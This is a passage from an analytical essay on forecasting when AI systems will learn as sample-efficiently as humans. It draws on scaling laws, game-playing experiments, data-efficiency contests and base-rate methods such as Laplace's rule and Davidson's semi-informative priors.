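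This guess is much more speculative than the claim that the algorithm exists. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers, whereas signals in the brain are sparse. The card also has too little memory, since 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would fill about 4,000 of them. A card that only matched the brain's speed would need 18 years to do as much computation as an 18-year-old's brain has done. Byrnes expects training to take many months instead, partly because people spend much of childhood on things that an AI developer wouldn't need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain is at least a million times faster than his upper limit.

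Sutskever makes the argument without relying on any theory of the cortex. He told Patel that evolution may well have given people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He is fairly sure that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a child of that age has spent most of its life in its parents' house. But people are also good at learning algebra and computer programming, which their distant ancestors didn't need. He takes this as a sign that "people might have just better machine learning, period".

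This is a good argument against an inborn talent for programming, but it doesn't rule out older abilities that programming uses. People were following instructions, planning journeys and sorting things into kinds long before computers existed. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for human learners, and dropped many versions that were too hard. So people may find these subjects easy to learn partly because others spent a long time making them easier.

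### How much do people know before they start?

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the familiar cues in their platform game both separately and together. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions, and the goal and the shortest route were the same in every version.

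| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways, or the arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 minutes each |
| Players must zigzag to climb ladders | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Textures hide which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead (monsters look like coins, ladders like fire) | 6.1 minutes |
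| Surfaces that work alike look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects and surfaces disappear | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and explored almost at random. Many gave up before the end, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

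What people already know can also mislead them. In a separate game, a princess was in plain view and rewards were hidden elsewhere. People went straight to the princess, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Dubey and colleagues also made a smaller game that a reinforcement-learning program could finish. People needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. When new textures replaced the familiar pictures, people needed 6,500 actions and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. Hiding all the visual cues slowed people elevenfold in the larger game. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, the program would still need over 100 times as many actions as people.

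Some of the remaining gap must come from prior knowledge, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the game's creators also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard to finish, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program was also inefficient by today's standards. Prior knowledge explains a large part of the human advantage in this game, but the experiment can't show how much of the rest comes from knowledge it didn't remove and how much comes from a better way of learning.

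Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a machine human-like knowledge. Their agent, EMPA, starts with the assumptions that the world contains objects, some of which move or pursue goals, and that contact between them has consequences. In a new game, it considers many possible sets of rules, favors those that best explain what it has seen, and plans by simulating the most probable set. It also explores by bringing together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch.

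Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, and measured each player's efficiency by how many levels they finished and how few steps they took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. A standard deep-learning program was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

EMPA's advantage came from purposeful exploration as well as knowledge. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced that exploration with largely random moves, EMPA failed badly on the games that were hard to explore. It also had help that people didn't. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described possible rules in the language that the games' designers had used, so the correct rules were always among its candidates. Nobody can supply such a list of candidates for most jobs.

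Even so, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people with a well-known inference method and no new discovery about the brain. This makes it more plausible that AI researchers mainly lack good starting assumptions and ways of exploring, rather than a better formula for adjusting weights. A forecaster who cares only about how little practice a machine needs to learn its next skill should count either kind of advance as the breakthrough.

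### Where could a head start come from?

A head start could come from a person's genes or from their childhood. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that the human genome is too small to store what a model learns in pre-training. It has about 3 billion letters with four possible values each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Even if the whole genome described the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them. Evolution can't have set those connections one by one, so people must learn most of what they know during their lives.

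But a small amount of information can make a big difference to learning. Patel suggests evolution supplied something like a model's training settings and the score that training tries to improve. Sutskever told him about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever thinks emotions may do the job of a value function, a part of some reinforcement-learning systems that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. The genome is too small to hold a huge store of inherited facts, but it could easily hold a short list of very useful hints, such as signals like these and EMPA's basic ideas about objects and goals.

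Childhood provides far more information than genes do, but the abilities of blind and deafblind people suggest that the quantity of sights and sounds isn't what matters. Other childhood experience may still matter a great deal, because even a deafblind child spends years handling objects, moving around and communicating by touch.

Patel's strongest reply is that a head start can't explain why, even after pre-training, models still need examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill. He also points out that a person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely, whereas AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with robots.

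The robot example is weaker than it looks, because people have decades of practice using their arms and a model trained mostly on text has none. Trained models do much better when a new task resembles their training data. They can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, and the best ones now solve unfamiliar puzzles in fewer moves than people. Office skills are the best evidence for Patel, since models' training data already covers them extensively.

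### Could the brain's size explain the gap?

Larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of error, and the brain may be larger than any model. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. A scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much data the extra size could save.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their errors. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team built to test its conclusions:

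$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited data. *A* and *B* set the sizes of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks.

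The computation that training requires is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. A developer with a fixed budget who raises *N* by 1% must therefore cut *D* by about 1%. This lowers the size error by about α% of itself and raises the data error by about β% of itself. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

So the size error is β/α times the data error, and together they come to (1 + β/α) times the data error. Now suppose the developer has unlimited parameters. The size error disappears, and a smaller amount of data, *D′*, is enough for the same total error:

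$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a saving of about 8.5 times. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a saving of about 7.1 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got 0.353 for both exponents, which also gives about 7.1.

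Making a model larger only slightly reduces the data it needs, because extra parameters don't reduce the error from limited data. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, that error is about equal to the error from limited model size. Eliminating the model-size error would therefore let the data error double without raising the total, and the data error doubles when the model has about a seventh of the data. A model 20 times larger, like the brain, would still need about a quarter of the data.

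Frontier models take in 50,000 to 500,000 times as many words as an adult. Dividing that ratio by seven still leaves a gap of about 7,000 to 70,000 times. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, so current models would not learn like people however large they became.

That conclusion depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the model starts from the best split, about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Most of its avoidable error comes from its small size, so unlimited parameters would reduce the data it needs by much more, a factor of about 170 by the corrected formula. But it would still need about 90 billion tokens, roughly 450 times an adult's 200 million.

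The formula also describes models that developers train in the usual way, mostly on fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, investigated how well models could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That number happens to match Patel's figure for an adult. With standard training, repeating the text too often or making the model too large eventually worsened the results, because the models fitted the training text too closely.

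A much stronger penalty on large weights, up to about 30 times the usual setting, fixed this. Error then fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.27, and averaging just three gave a lower error than the estimated floor for a single model of any size. Standard training would need about five times as much data to match the best combination of these methods.

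Applying the formula to infinitely large models is risky in any case. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as models move further beyond the budgets used to fit it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fits badly when a model has very little data for its size. The brain would be an extreme case, with about 500,000 synapses for every token an adult has heard or read. The formula's main results do survive sizable errors in the parameter counts used to derive them, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*.

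The biggest uncertainty is how much more efficiently people learn than AI models do to reach the same skill, which the word counts don't measure. The brain's size could explain nearly all of people's advantage if they are only ten times as efficient, but only a small part if they are thousands of times as efficient.

### From possibility to a forecast

The existence argument makes it very likely that some machine could learn from as little data as a person, but it doesn't help much in predicting when such a machine might be built. In 1850, birds were already proof that something heavier than air could fly. Nobody could have used them to predict that the Wright brothers would fly in 1903, and the brothers' aircraft didn't flap its wings as birds do.

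The human brain doesn't show that a better learning method would need little computation. Sutskever worries that neurons do more computation than researchers think, and there is some support for this. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, though much of that detail may not matter for thinking. Practice in a learned simulator also takes computation, so the first machine to match people's sample efficiency may use far more computation than a brain does.

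The brain is also no evidence that anything can learn from less data than the best human learners need. This limit matters less when learning speed is measured in calendar time, because a machine that needed as much data as people do could still learn faster than them wherever feedback is quick.

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think that AGI requires fast, efficient learning and that making current models larger won't provide it, but they disagree sharply about timing. Byrnes says a new approach will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years and could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years. In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, and later that month put the chance by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000.

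Byrnes expects a compact algorithm that a small group could find, and expects little work to remain once it starts producing impressive results. Bouchard thinks the missing knowledge could take more than a century to discover and sees no particular reason to expect it soon.

Some of Bouchard's evidence is out of date. Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, but AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. Bouchard's point about adaptation holds up better. AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed while it played in StarCraft's top league, so it couldn't learn from opponents it met repeatedly, even if they learned its habits.

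Bouchard's probabilities are also very low for someone who says that nobody knows when the discovery will come. If the discovery had a 50% chance of coming within 100 years, and were equally likely each year until it came, it would have about a 5% chance of coming in the first seven years. That is nearly 50 times Bouchard's limit for 2032. AGI needs more than this one discovery, so its probability should be lower than 5%, but Bouchard would need a separate argument to justify one 50 times lower.

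## How fast is sample efficiency improving?

A common way to put a date on human-level learning is to assume that machines will keep improving at their recent rate. Suppose machines need *G* times as much data as people to reach the same skill, and that each year they need *r* times less than the year before. The gap closes after *t* years, when

$$r^t = G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}.$$

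If AI's sample efficiency improves by a factor of 1.2 each year, a 1,000-fold gap with humans would take about 38 years to close, and a million-fold gap about 76. If it doubles each year, the same gaps would take about 10 and 20 years, and if it improves sixfold each year, about 4 and 8.

Estimates of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and machines differ enormously, but the rate of improvement affects the wait more. At the same rate, a millionfold gap would take only twice as long to close as a thousandfold gap. Raising the rate from 1.2-fold to 6-fold a year would cut the wait almost tenfold. To close a thousandfold gap by the start of 2043, machines' sample efficiency would have to multiply by about 1.5 each year. For a millionfold gap, it would have to multiply by about 2.4.

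Researchers have published many yearly rates of "algorithmic progress", but nearly all of them measure compute efficiency rather than sample efficiency, so they are the wrong input for the formula.

### What the published rates measure

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of error on text fell faster, halving about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year.

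The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of everything else. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a recipe and differed mainly in size. The average estimate of *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

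This estimate depends heavily on *k*. Using one Llama generation gives an estimate of fourfold progress a year, while using another gives twentyfold. The full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier range of 2 to 6.

A sixfold yearly saving in computation can also mean a smaller saving in data, because computation depends on parameters times tokens. If an improvement shrinks both by the same factor, the data needed falls each year by a factor of only the square root of six, about 2.4. A thousandfold gap then takes about eight years to close instead of four.

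Even this conversion can overstate gains in sample efficiency, because some advances save computation by using more data. Before 2022, developers commonly followed advice that led them to train very large models on relatively little text. The Chinchilla research showed that a smaller model trained on more text would reach the same error with less computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this change alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023's models. The change counts as algorithmic progress, although it made training less sample-efficient.

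The other complication is that *b* includes the quality of the training text. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* described an experiment that separated the effect of better text from that of better model recipes. Patel and a co-author took a typical public model recipe and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 (1.51 a year), and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, less than the product of the two yearly rates.

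Whether better text counts as better sample efficiency depends on the purpose of the forecast. A model learns more per word from filtered text, but it is no better at learning. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to learn from whatever happens there, since nobody can filter its experience in advance.

The table shows how long a gap would take to close if a forecaster treated each published rate as a rate of improvement in sample efficiency.

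| Source | What improved | Gain per year | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Computation, from better recipes only | 1.24 times | 32 years | 64 years |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Computation, from better recipes and text | 1.57 times | 15 years | 31 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | Computation, for recognising images | 1.7 times | 13 years | 26 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Computation, for predicting text | 2.8 times | 7 years | 13 years |
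| Ho and colleagues | Computation, for a given score on many tests | 6 times | 4 years | 8 years |

None of these really measures *r*. The choice among them still moves the forecast date by decades, so a forecaster who picks one without saying what it measures is more or less choosing the date.

### Has training become more sample-efficient?

Patel sees little recent gain in sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data. He thinks reinforcement learning does this too, because it uses computation to find good solutions and then trains the model to predict them, much as it would predict text from the internet.

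Patel argues that data must be driving most of the progress, partly because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. He reasons that a rival can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy training tricks this way. This is fairly weak evidence, since training tricks also spread when researchers publish their methods or change jobs. His later experiment is better evidence. By the square-root rule, a gain of 1.24 times a year in computation comes to about 1.11 times a year in data, and closing a thousandfold gap at that rate would take over 60 years.

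Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to think that learning from small amounts of data has improved slowly. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Multiplying the separate gains together implied a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the improvements combined gave only a 7.9-fold one. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, such as better data, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

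Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. A transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. If the trend held up to the amount of computation that notable models typically used in 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla change together account for 88% of the progress that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is somewhat uncertain because their largest model had only about 29 million parameters, far fewer than a typical notable model of 2023.

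The measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of growing transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with slightly older transformers. The models benefit from more computation each year, and someone who compares them with an LSTM will mistake part of that benefit for new ideas.

A human-like learner has to learn from little data, so gains at small scale are arguably the relevant ones. Training on the 200 million tokens that an adult has heard and read would take roughly 10^16 operations with a standard recipe. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at that scale since 2012. This means efficiency grew 1.3 times a year in computation and about 1.15 times a year in data, slower than the slowest rate in the worked example.

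However, the LessWrong forecaster who defends deep learning's efficiency points out that developers have had little reason to save data, because fresh text was plentiful and cheaper than learning more from old text. A slow trend during years when few people tried is a poor guide to what happens when many do. Patel's claim is also about training, whereas trained models have become much quicker at picking up new games in the past year. A company that wants an AI to learn one more job may care more about how quickly a trained model learns.

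### Getting more from the same text

The most direct evidence about sample efficiency comes from experiments that limit the text and let researchers do whatever they like with it.

The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that four passes over a collection of text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much fresh text, and that further passes help less and less. The paper's formula doesn't predict the harm Kim and colleagues found from too many passes, partly because its fit excluded most of the runs where this happened.

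Kim and colleagues cut the data needed to train a model from scratch about fivefold by using stronger penalties and averaging predictions. They also tried averaging with models that had already had ordinary pre-training and were being trained further on mathematics. Several such models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, did better together than one model trained once on all 73 billion. This reduced the data needed by a factor of about 17.5, more than in training from scratch, and the setting is closer to that of a person who learns a new subject after finishing school.

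*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model write extra training text. As the LessWrong forecaster describes it, a search program finds pairs of documents on similar themes, such as two articles about the same kind of engine. A model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first. It then writes new documents from the whole collection, and these are added to the training text. The idea is that ordinary training misses what related documents have in common because it treats each document separately.

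Yang and colleagues tested this with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. At best, the method achieved about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. If every doubling of data helps equally, that is equivalent to having about six times as much data, in addition to the gain from repeating data.

#### Training on patterns before words

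Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on patterns that contain no language. The patterns came from cellular automata, grids of coloured cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. A small random network supplied the rule for each grid. The researchers ran the grids, kept the ones that were hard to compress (and therefore neither static nor very repetitive), and trained the model to predict what came next. To do so, the model had to work out each grid's hidden rule from the earlier steps.

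Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns before normal text lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by up to 6%. The model also reached a given perplexity 1.4 to 1.6 times sooner. Surprisingly, the patterns helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested the claim again. With the original settings, they found nearly the same benefit, 5.4%. They then made the initial random numbers that represent each token fifty times smaller. Both models improved, but the one trained without the patterns improved more, and the difference disappeared.

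Stern and colleagues found that training on patterns first helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text and each method used its best starting values. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared. The small benefit is interesting because 100 million words is about what a child hears by the age of 12. However, the pattern training was added on top of the text training. When Stern and colleagues gave every method the same total computation, repeating the 100 million tokens of real text worked better than all the artificial alternatives. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they started training on text.

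#### The Slowrun contest

The largest savings come from NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest run by the company Q Labs. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest error on unseen text wins. Q Labs reports the result as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text a standard program would need to do equally well. One track has almost no limit on hardware or time.

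In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks. The entry combined models with 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 parameters per token of text. The usual recipe has one parameter per 20 tokens.

In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the figure to 12.9. The method trains a few models for a very long time and saves a copy of each after every second pass. After each save, it makes the weight adjustments large again, which pushes the model away from its current solution and towards a different one. Later copies also learn to match the predictions of the copy before. Finally, a short procedure sets how much each copy counts in a combined prediction, often favouring copies that are mediocre alone but correct the others' mistakes.

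On three tests of knowledge and common sense, the models needed on average 16 times less data than a standard program. But the best version still answered only 49% of easy school science questions correctly, with about four choices per question. Most 12-year-olds, who have heard about as many words as the model was trained on, would presumably do much better.

### Paying for data with computation

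Training a model of the same size once on 1.29 billion tokens would take as much computation as 12.9 passes over 100 million tokens. q0 made 960 passes, about 74 times as many, and each pass took more computation than usual because the text went through some of the model's layers five times. Q Labs says that even the contest's one-hour track allows 100 times the computation of a standard single pass.

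Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining also takes extra computation for the search, the writing model and the writing itself. EfficientZero V2 likewise uses more computation to learn Atari games from less data, by revisiting old play and practising in its simulator. The LessWrong forecaster expects that once researchers have used up the few methods that save both data and computation, further savings in data will increasingly require extra computation. His example of a method that saves both was training on cellular automata. Stern and colleagues' later result means it no longer works as an example, which strengthens his general point.

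The trade makes sense for developers as long as computation grows faster than text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows about 3%, while the computation developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. They also avoided the need to run many models at once by training a single model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the group's advantage at an eighth of the size.

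People may also be using more computation to learn from less data. Greenblatt's rough figure for a lifetime of human thought, 3 × 10^23 operations, is about 10^15 operations for each word an adult has heard or read. q0 used a little over 10^13 operations per token. The comparison is loose because the brain does much besides language, but it suggests that machines have room to use more computation on each example.

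They may need to use that computation differently, though. Going from 256 passes to 960 took nearly four times the computation but raised q0's data efficiency by only about 8%, from about 12 to 12.9, so this method is close to its limit.

### Where the trend line breaks

Between March and June 2026, the Slowrun record rose from 10 to 12.9, a rate of 2.8 times a year. Much of the increase came from extra passes that were already adding very little, and the easiest improvements in a new contest usually come first. The rate may therefore not last for the nearly seven years it would take to close a thousandfold gap.

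Any such trend must also end eventually. If a machine matched the sample efficiency of an adult who has taken in 200 million tokens, and then improved sixfold every year for ten years, it would learn everything that adult knows from about three tokens. This is impossible because no learner can know an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's phone number, without encountering it.

Gains from better data have a nearer limit. Most of the public collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were selected from the same scrape of the web, and better selection can improve that data only so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that companies have so far improved their data by drawing on skills people already have. To go beyond the best human examples, AI systems will have to produce better ones themselves, which is possible but harder. Forethought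 also thinks that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, because some of the gains appear only at larger scale. If growth in computation slows after 2030, as Patel expects, algorithmic progress should slow too.

Small experiments can mislead in both directions. The benefit of cellular automata disappeared with more text, while the advantage of transformers grew with scale. Researchers could therefore miss an important idea because it looks useless in a small test. Kim and colleagues' formulas predict that their fivefold saving will hold with much more text, but nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change the estimates for larger models by nearly a factor of ten.

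Progress has also come in jumps. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is larger. An average rate spreads such a jump over the surrounding years, which matters little if the gap will close through many small improvements. But if it will close mainly through one invention, as Byrnes expects, the earlier rate of progress gives almost no information about when that invention will come.

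## How often do breakthroughs of this kind arrive?

If one invention will close most of the gap, a forecaster can ignore the trend and use a base rate, which is how often such inventions have appeared in the past. This method requires almost no knowledge of how AI works, which makes it attractive when the experts disagree this much. But the forecaster has to choose which past events count as similar and when to start counting, and these choices can change the answer tenfold.

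### From a yearly chance to a forecast

Suppose that a breakthrough has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year until it comes. The chance that it doesn't come in a given year is 1 − *h*, so the chance that it stays away for *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^n. The chance *P* that it arrives at some point in those years is whatever remains:

$$P = 1-(1-h)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}.$$

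A 40% chance over 20 years is therefore about 2.5% a year. A yearly chance of 2%, from dividing 40% by 20, would give only 33% over 20 years. A 50% chance within 12 years, close to the midpoint of Sutskever's range, is about 5.6% a year. Over the 16 years left before 2043, a yearly chance of 2.5% gives 34% and one of 5.6% gives 60%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 24% for both inventions, the basic algorithms and fast learning, comes to about 1.4% a year.

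Nobody knows *h*, though, and this uncertainty changes the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks *h* is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The chance of a breakthrough within 20 years is then 64% or 10%, which averages to 37%. If ten years pass without a breakthrough, the lower value becomes more likely, and the forecaster's estimate for the next year falls from 2.75% to about 2.2%. Laplace's rule of succession makes the same calculation over every possible value of *h*.

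### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer starts by treating every value of the unknown chance *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. For an invention that has failed to appear in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value explains the failures:

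$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. AI research began in earnest at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a one in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

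Davidson thinks this is far too optimistic. Before any failures have been observed, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%. If it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

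After decades of failure, counting attempts in years rather than months barely changes the forecast, but counting them by research effort rather than time still changes it greatly. Suppose researchers have been looking for a fast learning method since 1956 and their number has grown by 11% a year. After a long record of failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of success by a given date roughly equal to the share of all attempts up to that date that are still to come.

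- Counting years, there have been 70 attempts by the end of 2026 and there will be 16 more before 2043. The chance of success is about 18%.
- Counting each researcher's year of work as an attempt, the total will grow about 5.3-fold over those 16 years, so over four-fifths of all the attempts are still to come. The chance of success is about 81%.

Both calculations use the same history. The first assumes that a year of work by thousands of people contributes no more than a year of work by a few dozen, and the second assumes that the ten-thousandth researcher contributes as much as the tenth.

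### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of learning from failure but replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success on the very first attempt. If that is 1/*N*, and beliefs change with failure at the rate Davidson usually prefers, the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* attempts cancels nearly everything, and leaves

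$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ more attempts}) = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2. Davidson's central value for AGI is 300, which is equivalent to believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. That gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson reached 300 by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievement. Ambitious goals pursued by a serious scientific field suggested anything from 1/300 to 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest less than 1/130. Before AI began to solve such problems, a well-known mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and says that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

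If we apply the same formula to fast learning, with a deadline at the start of 2043, the result depends heavily on the inputs. The second start date below is the year of AlexNet, when modern deep learning took off.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 18% | 52% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

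The start date matters a lot to an optimist but hardly at all to a pessimist, because someone who expected the search to take centuries isn't surprised by 70 years of failure and so learns little from it.

A yearly chance of 2.5% is hard to get from this method because *N* + *n* would have to equal 40. That is impossible when *n* is already 70. With a 2012 start, it would require a first-trial probability of 1/26, well above the 1/50 that Davidson considers difficult to exceed for AGI.

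But fast learning might be easier than AGI. Davidson names sample-efficient learning as one possible prerequisite of AGI. His central value gives AGI a 25% chance in the first hundred years of research. If AGI consists of four equally hard and independent parts, each must have about a 71% chance over the same period. Fast learning alone then has a first-trial probability of about 1/42 and a 13% chance of arriving before 2043, instead of 4%. Davidson acknowledges that real parts are unlikely to be independent, but some increase seems right.

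#### Counting researchers and computation

Davidson also repeated the AGI forecast with two other definitions of an attempt. One counts each 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI as an attempt, which allows for diminishing returns because each new 1% takes more work than the last. He set the probability that the first attempt would succeed so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, which meant more attempts each year, and his central estimate for 2036 doubled from 4% to 8%.

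When fast learning is treated as one of four parts, the same change raises the chance only from 13% to about 16%. Assuming more future attempts also means counting more past failures, and those failures lower an optimist's estimate more than a pessimist's.

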